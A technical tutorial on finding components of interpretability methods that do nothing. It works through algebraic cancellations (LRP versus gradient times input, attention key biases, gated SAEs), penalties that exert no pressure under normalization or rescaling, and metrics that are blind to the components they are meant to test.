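# How to detect parts of interpretability methods that do nothing

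## What it means for a component to do nothing

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Ordinary testing records only a model's outputs, while interpretability looks for the reasons behind them, usually inside the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the need for this field to the fact that people specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. A trained network is a large collection of numbers, called weights. It produces more numbers as it processes an input, and researchers call the vector of these numbers at one layer for one input position (such as a word in a text) an activation.

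An interpretability method turns information about a model's workings into a form that people can read, such as a heat map over an image or a list of concepts. Most methods take several steps. For example, a method might rescale the activations, feed them to a small network whose training loss has several terms, and rank the results with a purpose-built score. Each separable part, whether a transform, loss term, module or processing step, is a component of the method. Occasionally a component turns out to make no difference. This happens across machine learning, and some of the clearest cases come from outside interpretability.

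### The methods and their parts

Attribution methods score how much each feature of an input contributed to the model's output. In an image, the features are pixels and the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the most influential regions. Many of these methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each pixel. Others, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, work with almost any kind of model. Attributions show which inputs mattered, but not how the network used them.

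A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where most of the strengths z are zero. Each direction, together with its strength, is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 latents for a fairly small language model, with only 80 to 320 active at a time, depending on the setting.

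A regularizer is a term that researchers add to the training loss to push the solution toward a property they want. The standard SAE loss contains one:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, so the squared difference measures the reconstruction error. The regularizer λ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths times a chosen weight λ, and it is meant to keep the number of active latents low.

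### Redundant, inactive, dispensable

A component can fail to matter in three ways, and "idle" is a convenient word for all of them.

A component is *redundant* if the method computes exactly the same function without it, or could do so with other parameter values. For example, suppose a method doubles every number at an early step and halves the results at a later one. If the steps in between only compute weighted sums, the doubling and halving cancel for every input. If the only step in between adds 1, they don't cancel, because x becomes x + 0.5 instead of x + 1. Other parameter values matter when a method multiplies by two matrices in a row. Deleting one multiplication changes the result, but replacing the remaining matrix with the product of the two restores it exactly.

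Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, describe a redundant component inside thousands of working language models. Attention is the step that sets how much each word draws on the others. It multiplies a "query" vector for one word with a "key" vector for each word to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The common design also adds a learned vector, the key bias, to every key. This shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the key bias drops out. (*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) introduces the underlying property of softmax with the words "as is well known".)

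An *inactive* component could act but did not in a given run, because its condition never held or its gradient was zero. A penalty on values above 10 is inactive if no value in the run exceeds 3, but it might have an effect on other data. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), which describes a library for finding bugs in deep learning code, gives the example of a parameter θ that enters the output as θ². At θ = 0 its gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not change it, although any other value would change the output.

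Data can make a component do nothing in less obvious ways. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares explanations that turn each column of a data table into a curve of effects. When a column has only two values, such as yes and no, every curve is equivalent to a straight line through two points, so a linear model can do just as well with the raw column. For a column of ages, the curve may matter a great deal. The paper excludes every dataset with more than 60% two-valued columns, because a comparison of curves could not have succeeded on those datasets.

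A *dispensable* component changes the computation but brings no measurable gain over leaving it out or using something simpler. An elaborate classifier that performs only as well as logistic regression is dispensable on that task, even if the two disagree on many individual examples. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a real gain of half a point could easily go undetected. A finding that a component is dispensable therefore applies only to the tasks, metric and sample size used, and a larger test may overturn it. A proof of redundancy, by contrast, also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

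### Why idle components stay silent

A program with an idle component usually runs without an error message. Gwardys lists examples: a layer that the program never calls, or an optimizer (the routine that updates the weights) that the programmer created before swapping in a new final layer, so that the new layer is never trained. The loss still falls somewhat because the optimizer still updates the other weights. The programmer discovers the defect after days of computing time, if at all. Interpretability tools also fail without an error message, as when a steering vector stops working. Steering vectors, which Barez and colleagues mention, are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

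A fall in a loss term is only weak evidence that the term has its intended effect. Suppose an SAE halves every strength z and doubles the length of every direction d. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty λ‖z‖₁ halves, but no latent has switched off. Barez and colleagues give this as the reason SAE training typically fixes the length of every direction at 1.

A method's final score measures all its steps together. Selbæk and Hammer rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation of the model and report R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the rebuilt version reproduces on unseen data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In a version of the test that also fits a coefficient for each curve, SHAP explanations scored 0.823. Selbæk and Hammer then put the model's own predictions through the same smoothing and fitting steps,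 without any explanation, and got 0.781. They take the gap as proof that the explanations contribute something, and for SHAP the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0013). But the gap is 0.042, so anyone who saw only the 0.823 would credit SHAP with a score that the other steps nearly reach without it.

### An idle component or a blind metric

Suppose researchers replace a component with random numbers, rerun the evaluation and get the same score. The component may do nothing, or the metric may be *blind* to it, meaning that the score would not change even if the component did something. The score is the same in either case, and both explanations can be true at once.

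To tell an idle component from an insensitive metric, researchers need a change that ought to move the metric. Namazifar and colleagues replaced the key biases of a trained sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy stayed at 0.9644 to four decimals. Doing the same to the query biases cut accuracy to 0.7007, and doing it to the value biases cut it to 0.4908, about chance. Since accuracy responds to changes in the other two attention biases, the unchanged score points to an idle key bias, which agrees with the earlier algebra.

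Selbæk and Hammer tested their own metric in a similar way before using it to compare explanations. They shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but destroys the link between a feature's value and its effect. The R² for SHAP, this time without fitted coefficients, fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than guessing the average. Some established metrics did badly on damaged explanations. Infidelity failed to detect the shuffled curves, while complexity and sparseness gave a better score to the damaged explanation than to the intact one. The failure of complexity and sparseness is not so surprising, because they measure how an explanation spreads its scores over the features, without reference to the model.

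A metric can also give a high score to a representation that contains no relevant information. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) takes metrics that compare a learned representation with the true factors behind the data and applies them to encoders whose output is independent of those factors. These encoders should score about zero. R² came closest to that, but metrics based on mutual information gave clearly higher scores, and one correlation metric stayed inflated as the sample grew. If such an encoder and a new method both score well on a metric, we can conclude little about the new method from its score.

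The same problem can make something that is present look absent. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how much of a given direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace that captures moral content in a language model's activations. At the position where the model settles whether to refuse a request, directions already known to carry moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. A low score at that position therefore cannot show that a direction has no moral content. The known directions score low because the activations there vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so even a random direction typically projects onto any three-dimensional subspace with a length of about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45.

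Much of the argument over SAEs depends on this distinction. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at random values come close to fully trained ones on standard metrics. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on random networks often score similarly to SAEs trained on trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues blame the metrics and explicitly decline to condemn SAEs. That caution seems right, since the parts they left trainable may also have contributed to the scores.

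### Ablating a method and ablating a model

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest fixed. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces the term's use for technical systems to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, and notes that ablation has become a broad category in deep learning. This breadth causes confusion in interpretability, where an ablation can target either the method or the model that the method studies.

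Ablating a method tests the researcher's own tool. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan such experiments, describes their aim as attributing a method's performance to its major components, and it counts both removing and changing a component as ablation. For example, a researcher could train an SAE without its sparsity penalty. If the results stay the same, the method doesn't need the penalty, at least in that setting.

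Ablating a model is itself an interpretability technique, in which researchers disable part of the network and check whether some behaviour survives. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the two usual methods: zero ablation sets the part's values to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset. If the behaviour survives, the technique has not failed, but the part may still normally help produce that behaviour. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so one takes over when another is disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this "hydra effect" as a reason ablating part of a model can leave its behaviour unchanged.

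The key bias is a borderline case because it is part of a network. The experiment still counts as an ablation of a method, because Namazifar and colleagues were asking whether the design of attention needs the bias at all, rather than trying to explain what a particular model does.

### What is at stake

The amount of work that idle components waste varies widely. The key bias makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters in a transformer layer. Its share is much larger in BitFit, which adapts a trained model by adjusting only its bias terms. Namazifar and colleagues froze the key biases of one model in BitFit and cut the number of trainable parameters by 11.1%, with no significant change in the results. Interpretability methods can require far more compute. Barez and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that span several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours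 to train for a model with 9 billion parameters. An idle component in a method of that size wastes a lot of compute, as well as the researchers' time.

A component that does nothing can also get credit for a gain that another component produced. When a paper adds several components at once and reports one improvement, readers tend to credit the most novel component, and later papers reuse it. The gain may have come from something more ordinary, such as a better learning rate, which nobody then studies.

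For AI safety, the worst effect of components that do nothing is probably false confidence. People may believe a model is safe because someone has analysed parts of it, which Barez and colleagues call perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research. An elaborate method can strengthen that belief without adding any evidence. A plausible explanation doesn't show that the method worked, because some methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain.

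## Algebraic proofs that a transform cancels or a method equals a simpler one

Researchers can find some components that do nothing by showing algebraically that two formulas reduce to the same expression. In interpretability, the best-known case is probably layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. In a large class of networks, its basic version gives the same scores as a method that can be written in about one line of code.

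### LRP and gradient times input

LRP starts from the network's output and passes it backward one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input features. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, R. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give the basic rule, which they call the simple rule or LRP-0:

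Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j. The total zⱼ is the input to unit j's nonlinearity. Each unit therefore passes its relevance down to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its total.

The simpler method is gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. It needs no custom layer-by-layer rule because deep learning libraries compute the derivatives automatically.

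*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows that the two methods give the same result in networks built from ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The proof is short for a network with one hidden layer, where hⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ) and the output is y = c + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ.

1. The output's relevance is y itself. Hidden unit j contributed vⱼhⱼ to it, so it receives (vⱼhⱼ / y) · y = vⱼhⱼ. The output has cancelled.
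2. Unit j passes (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · vⱼhⱼ to feature i. After reordering, this is xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (hⱼ / zⱼ) · vⱼ.
3. If unit j is on, hⱼ = zⱼ and the ratio hⱼ / zⱼ is 1. If it is off, hⱼ = 0 and the ratio is 0. The derivative of a ReLU takes the same two values in the same two cases.
4. Summing over the hidden units gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ReLU′(zⱼ) · vⱼ. By the chain rule, the sum is the derivative of y with respect to xᵢ.

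*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves by induction that the same cancellation happens at every layer of a deeper network. Its Proposition 1 also shows that, for any nonlinearity f, LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the chain rule uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the derivative f′(z). For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are equal, so the modified gradient is the ordinary gradient.

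A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let x = (1, 2), with

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

LRP first splits the output of 5 into 6 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. One third of the input to h₁ came from x₁ and two thirds from x₂, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 4. The input to h₂ was 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, for a total of 1, so x₁ gets 2 · (−1) = −2 and x₂ gets (−1) · (−1) = 1. The total scores are 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 4 + 1 = 5 for x₂.

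For gradient times input, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 0, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 · 1 − 1 · (−0.5) = 2.5. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0 and 5 again.

### Biases and the stabilizer

The equality depends on two details of the LRP rule, and published versions differ in both. The first is whether the denominator zⱼ includes the bias. Suppose h₁ in the example has a bias of 1, so that h₁ = 4 and y = 7. With the bias in the denominator, LRP still gives (0, 5), as does gradient times input. These scores add up to 5 rather than 7 because the remaining relevance of 2 is assigned to the bias. Without the bias in the denominator, LRP distributes the whole output over the inputs, and the scores become about (0.67, 6.33). They then add up to 7 but no longer match gradient times input.

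The other detail is a small number ε that many versions, called ε-LRP, add to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. With ε = 0.1 the scores in the original example are about (0.12, 4.69), and as ε shrinks they approach (0, 5). Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives this limit exactly, without any division, so it has no stability problem. Adding ε multiplies what passes through a unit by |z| / (|z| + ε), so a large ε suppresses weakly driven units but hardly affects strongly driven ones. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, recommend the ε-rule when the user wants sparser and less noisy explanations, and a large ε does change the scores in that way.

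In a ReLU network with a negligible ε, LRP's whole backward procedure is redundant, because gradient times input gives the same result. Matching heat maps from LRP-0 and gradient times input on such a network are therefore no evidence for either method. The proof doesn't establish whether gradient times input is a good explanation, only that LRP-0 is exactly as good. Ancona and colleagues also use the proof to implement ε-LRP for other networks in five lines of code, by overriding the derivative of each nonlinearity with the ratio f(z)/z and leaving the rest of the backward pass to the library.

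### Where the equality fails

With other nonlinearities, f(z)/z and f′(z) differ. For tanh at z = 1, the ratio is 0.76 and the derivative is 0.42. Ancona and colleagues note that the ratio is still meaningful for tanh because it is the average slope between 0 and z. It has no such meaning for the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's derivative is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50 and grows without limit as z approaches zero. When Ancona and colleagues tried ε-LRP on networks with sigmoid units, the scores concentrated on a few features and the method failed to produce meaningful maps, so LRP's difference from gradient times input made it worse here.

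Other propagation rules also break the equality. The γ-rule, for instance, gives more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones. In its extreme form, only positive contributions count. In the original example, h₁ then receives the entire output of 5, and the scores become about (1.67, 3.33). The first feature gets a third of the credit, whereas LRP-0 gave it none.

If the model is simple enough, the equality can also extend to methods that the proof doesn't cover. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, ε-LRP and three other attribution methods give identical scores on a linear model. They also found that a small network for classifying film reviews was so close to linear that the five methods were practically indistinguishable on it, which means a benchmark on that network could not have ranked them.

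Transformers, the architecture of current language models, are a harder case because they multiply computed quantities together. If y = a · b, with a = 3 and b = 4, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 12, for a total of 24, twice the output. Normalization layers cause the opposite problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged, and the gradient-times-input scores of its entries sum to roughly zero.

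Current variants of LRP fix these failures separately for each type of operation. Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching (RelP) treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalization layers as constants during the backward pass, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities multiply. For smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which computes z times the sigmoid of z, it holds the sigmoid constant, so the remaining slope is exactly the ratio f(z)/z from Ancona and colleagues' proof. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines RelP as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model, which has the same forward pass as the original but a modified backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits of individual neurons with a version of RelP that modifies the gradient only at nonlinear operations and products.

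These modifications make a large difference in at least some parts of a transformer, even though the same family of rules is redundant in a ReLU network. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching, which uses the same formula with unmodified gradients. Both methods estimate the effect of replacing an activation in the model with the one from a different prompt, and the researchers measured the true effects by making the replacements. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, across 100 pairs of prompts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects under attribution patching and 0.956 under RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

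### An invertible map before a linear probe

Researchers often transform activations before training a probe on them. They may rotate the activations, rescale each dimension, or "whiten" them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These are all invertible linear maps, apart from a shift that the probe's bias can absorb.

A linear probe predicts a property from an activation a with the formula wᵀa + b. If an invertible matrix M transforms the activation first, the new probe can use the weights w′ = M⁻ᵀw, and then

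w′ᵀ(Ma) = wᵀM⁻¹Ma = wᵀa

Every probe on the original activations therefore has a counterpart on the transformed activations that makes identical predictions, and vice versa. If training only minimizes prediction error, the lowest achievable error is the same with and without the map M. M is redundant because the probe's weights can compensate for it.

This argument holds only if the best probe is unique. If there are fewer training examples than activation dimensions, many probes fit the data perfectly, and scaling can affect which one the solver returns. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used 8,000 prompts for activations with 4,096 dimensions so that their unregularized probe would have only one solution.

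A ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss, ends the equivalence. The twin probes make the same predictions, but their weights usually have different lengths and so incur different penalties. Only rotations and reflections preserve length and still cancel. Emneby and colleagues derive a formula that makes the effect easy to see. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

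w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance along the direction, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Now stretch one direction by a factor s. Its covariance grows by s and its variance by s², and after converting the weight back to the original units we get cov / (σ² + λ/(ns²)). Stretching a direction tenfold thus has the same effect as cutting its penalty by a factor of 100.

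Whitening sets the variance to 1 in every direction, so the ridge penalty shrinks all directions by the same factor, 1 / (1 + λ/n). Converted back to the original units, the probe points in the same direction as the ordinary least squares solution for any λ. The penalty only makes the probe's predictions less extreme.

Emneby and colleagues' experiments suggest that this influence is useful. They trained probes to read a person's year of birth from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they took the activation's component along that direction from a prompt about one person and inserted it into the activation from a prompt about another. If the model relies on the direction, its guess of the birth decade should move toward the first person's. With the unregularized probe, the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no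 swap. With a ridge probe, it was 7.1. The researchers chose the ridge penalty using this same test, which favours the ridge probe somewhat, but they had only about a dozen penalties to choose from. If they had whitened the activations first, every penalty would have given the unregularized probe's useless direction.

### A bias on attention keys

The key bias, as the previous section explained, adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query. For a query q, a bias b and the key kₜ at position t, that amount is q · b:

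q · (kₜ + b) = q · kₜ + q · b

Softmax divides e raised to each score by the sum of all such terms, so a shared factor of e^(q·b) cancels from the numerator and denominator. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) reaches the same result while deriving a transformer's gradients by hand.

The other two attention biases behave differently. A query bias adds b · kₜ to the score. This term varies with position, so it does not cancel. However, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that in attention without normalization, the model can produce the same term without a query bias if its input vectors contain a constant direction.

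Because attention weights sum to 1, the value bias passes through the weighted average unchanged and adds a constant to the result. Multi-head attention usually sends that result through another linear layer, and if that layer has its own bias, it can supply the same constant. A designer can then leave out the value bias without losing any function the model could compute. In this sense, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* is right to count it as irrelevant in multi-head attention. Namazifar and colleagues are also right to call it very important, since randomizing it in a trained model changes the constant and ruins the predictions. Deleting it from a trained model therefore requires adjusting the other bias.

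The proof for the key bias holds only if nothing position-dependent happens between adding the bias and taking the dot product. Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the model adds the bias before the rotation, the extra term becomes the dot product of the rotated query with a copy of b that is rotated differently at each position. Suppose the rotated query is (1, 0), the bias is (1, 0), and the rotation is 90 degrees per position. The bias then adds 1, 0 and −1 to the scores at positions 0, 1 and 2, so it no longer cancels and can make the model favor some distances between words over others. A bias added after the rotation would still cancel. Namazifar and colleagues tested RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2, none of which rotates its keys, so their result does not carry over to every current model.

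### The gated sparse autoencoder

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces a new kind of SAE to fix a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which switches latents off but also lowers the strengths of those that stay on. For example, if a single latent should have strength 1 and λ = 1, the loss (1 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 0.5, half the true value.

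Their gated SAE separates the two jobs. For each latent, one path decides whether it is on and another computes its strength:

gate: the latent is on if w · x + g > 0
strength: p = ρ(w · x) + m, or zero if this is negative

The two paths share the direction w, an arrangement that researchers call tied weights. Each has its own bias (g and m), and ρ is a positive scale factor. This looks like a considerably more elaborate encoder than the usual one. But multiplying the gate's condition by ρ and adding m − ρg to both sides turns it into

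p > m − ρg

The gate therefore only compares the strength p with a fixed threshold θ = m − ρg. A standard encoder does the same if its activation function outputs p when p is positive and exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to θ when p crosses a positive threshold. With ρ = 2, g = −1 and m = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 2.5. An input with w · x = 1.2 opens the gate and has strength 2.9, so both encoders return 2.9. An input with w · x = 0.9 has strength 2.3 and leaves the gate closed, so both return 0.

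Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this proof themselves. The proof requires tied weights, because with separate directions the gate could respond to something that the strength does not reflect. The gated encoder also has a redundant parameter. Apart from the direction, it has three numbers per latent (g, m and ρ), while the JumpReLU encoder needs only two (m and θ). We could fix ρ at 1 and still reach every threshold by choosing g.

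### Equal functions can train differently

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried removing ρ, and performance dropped slightly. The encoder can compute the same functions with or without ρ, so the reason must lie in training. The sparsity penalty acts on the gate's input, w · x + g, and ρ lets the strengths grow without making that input larger. A second comparison in the same paper also suggests that training matters. The researchers froze the directions of an ordinary trained SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for the strengths. The result has the same architecture as a gated SAE, and it corrected the underestimated strengths, but it achieved only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement. Most of the improvement came from the better directions that the gated SAE learns during training.

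The gate also helps with training. A hard threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust it from the reconstruction error. The gated design adds a loss term that trains the gate's input directly, which increases the computation per training step by 50%. After training, a user can convert the gated SAE to the JumpReLU form without losing anything.

Optimizers also cause differences. Scaling affects even plain gradient descent. If we multiply an input by s, each step moves the corresponding weight, measured in the original units, s² times as far. But if we rotate the parameter space, the path of gradient descent rotates with it. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls this property rotation equivariance and proves it for stochastic gradient descent.

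The same paper illustrates that Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, lacks this property. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of that coordinate's recent gradients, so on the first step every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to about (1.4, 2.8). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is (1, 0) in the original ones. Gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

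*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures how much this matters in a model that fits a matrix. Rotating the model's internal coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. With gradient descent, the parameters were also unchanged once rotated back, apart from rounding errors below 10⁻¹⁵. With Adam, a rotation that mixed all the coordinates changed the final fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs had no effect, as theory predicts. According to the paper, no rotation can be best for Adam on average if the initial weights are random with no preferred direction. A redundant rotation may therefore change the result of a particular run without improving training on average.

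Training differences don't arise in every case. In a model without rotary embeddings, the loss does not depend on the key bias, so the bias has zero gradient and doesn't affect the gradients of the other weights. Apart from rounding, the model should train the same way with or without it. Namazifar and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 from scratch three times with the key bias and three times without. The average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250. Training differences are more likely when two designs can reach the same functions with different parameter values, as with the gated SAE.

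Attribution scores can also differ between networks that give the same output on every valid input. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss networks that read DNA, where each position in the sequence has four inputs, one for each base, and exactly one of them is 1. Subtracting a constant from all four weights at a position and adding it to the bias therefore leaves the output unchanged for every valid sequence. Suppose the four weights are 5, 5, 5 and 6. If the first base is present, gradient times input gives it a score of 5 with these weights, but −0.25 once the mean of 5.25 is subtracted from them. Because the constant is arbitrary, a convention is needed to fix it, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean.

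### How to look for a cancellation

The first step is to write the whole method as a single formula, from its input to the number or vector it returns. Papers often describe each component in a separate section with its own notation, which makes cancellations hard to notice. For example, the gate and the strength of the gated SAE look independent until both are written in terms of w · x.

The next step is to look for invariances, meaning changes to a component that leave the final result the same. A few account for most of the cases above:

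- Two linear maps in a row merge into one.
- Softmax ignores a shift that all its inputs share.
- Weights that sum to 1 pass a constant through unchanged.
- A ReLU passes on a positive scale factor, since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so a later layer can undo it. (The same property can disarm penalties on the size of weights.)

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives an example from attention. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix P and the key matrix by the inverse of P's transpose leaves all attention scores unchanged, because P and its inverse cancel in the dot product. An interpretability method that assigns meaning to single coordinates of the query vectors therefore relies on something the attention scores do not determine. As with the key bias, a rotation between the two matrices generally breaks the cancellation.

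The last step is to confirm the result numerically by computing both versions on random inputs with random weights. Algebra done by hand often contains mistakes, and a single clear mismatch is enough to expose one. The biases should be nonzero, and some libraries set them all to zero in a new network. In the LRP example above, a test with zero biases would pass whether or not the denominator included them.

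Small mismatches are normal because computers round numbers. Namazifar and colleagues set the key biases of four trained models to 0, 1, 10 or random values, and the models' final activations changed by at most 0.0001. In exact arithmetic, they would not have changed. Setting the query or value biases the same way changed one model's activations by up to 100. The simplest way to check whether a mismatch comes from rounding is to repeat the calculation with more digits. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers typically shrinks a rounding error by a factor of many millions and leaves a real difference unchanged.

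## Penalties and constraints that exert no pressure

A penalty affects a network only during training, through its gradient, whereas the cancellations in the previous section happen while a method computes its output. The penalty can have a plausible value at every step, and even fall steadily, without pushing the network toward the property its designers wanted. Algebra can reveal this too, but it has to include how the loss changes with the parameters.

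### L2 penalties in normalized networks

The most familiar regularizer for neural networks is the L2 penalty λ‖w‖², the same term as the ridge penalty on probes. People usually justify it by arguing that small weights give a simpler function, which is less likely to fit noise in the training data. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that this justification fails in networks with normalization layers.

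Batch normalization, the best-known kind, standardizes the input to each unit. If the unit computes a weighted sum s = w · x, the layer subtracts the mean of s over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation:

output = g(γ · (s − mean(s)) / sd(s) + β)

Here g is the nonlinearity, and γ and β are learned numbers. If we multiply w by a positive number α, the sum, its mean and its standard deviation all scale by α, so α cancels and the output stays the same for every input. But the penalty changes from λ‖w‖² to λα²‖w‖². With α = 0.1, it falls to a hundredth of its value. Shrinking the weights can therefore bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the function any simpler, and λ does not affect which function is best.

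The L2 penalty still affects how fast the network learns, because shrinking the weights raises the effective learning rate. If we divide the weights w by 10, a change of a given size in w has ten times the effect on the output, so the gradient is ten times larger. The weight vector is also a tenth as long, so one step of gradient descent turns it about 100 times as far. In general, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate the researcher sets.

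Without the penalty, the weights keep growing. The data loss doesn't change along the direction of w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. The effective learning rate then falls toward zero. With the penalty, growth and shrinkage balance at a length proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ), apparently by mistake, since its own formulas for the two factors give the product.)

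Van Laarhoven checked the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a four-layer convolutional network. Among the many combinations of η and λ tested, those with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. In a second experiment, which reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect until it was large enough to distort the steps.

A researcher who removes the L2 penalty from a normalized network without retuning the learning rate may well get worse results and mistakenly conclude that the penalty prevented overfitting. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately with and without the penalty.

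Networks without normalization allow a weaker form of the same escape. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose two weight matrices with a ReLU between them have lengths 4 and 1, so that the L2 penalty is 16 + 1 = 17 (with λ = 1). Halving the first matrix, along with its layer's biases, and doubling the second leaves the function unchanged but lowers the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8. Further rescaling cannot lower it, because the product of the lengths has to stay at 4. The penalty still limits that product, but more weakly as the network gets deeper. Doubling the length of one matrix in a balanced network and then rebalancing doubles the penalty if there are two matrices, but raises it by only 7% if there are 20.

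Liu and colleagues designed a penalty that rebalancing cannot reduce. With it, the accuracy of a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.72% to 91.06%. That gain is only slightly larger than the standard error for 10,000 test images. The new penalty also contains a term that favours sparse weights, so even a reliable gain would not show that making the penalty immune to rebalancing helped.

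### The same escape in sparse autoencoders

The L1 penalty of a standard SAE can also shrink without making the latents any sparser, because longer decoder directions can make up for lower activations. Dividing the encoder's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the decoder's weights by 10 makes the penalty ten times smaller, with the same reconstruction and the same active latents. If the reconstruction error was 2 and the penalty 15, the total loss falls from 17 to 3.5, and using a factor of 100 instead lowers it to 2.15.

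A different penalty on the strengths would not help. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out that rescaling can make any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily small, and that this generally remains possible with a deeper, nonlinear decoder. The decoder weights need their own restriction.

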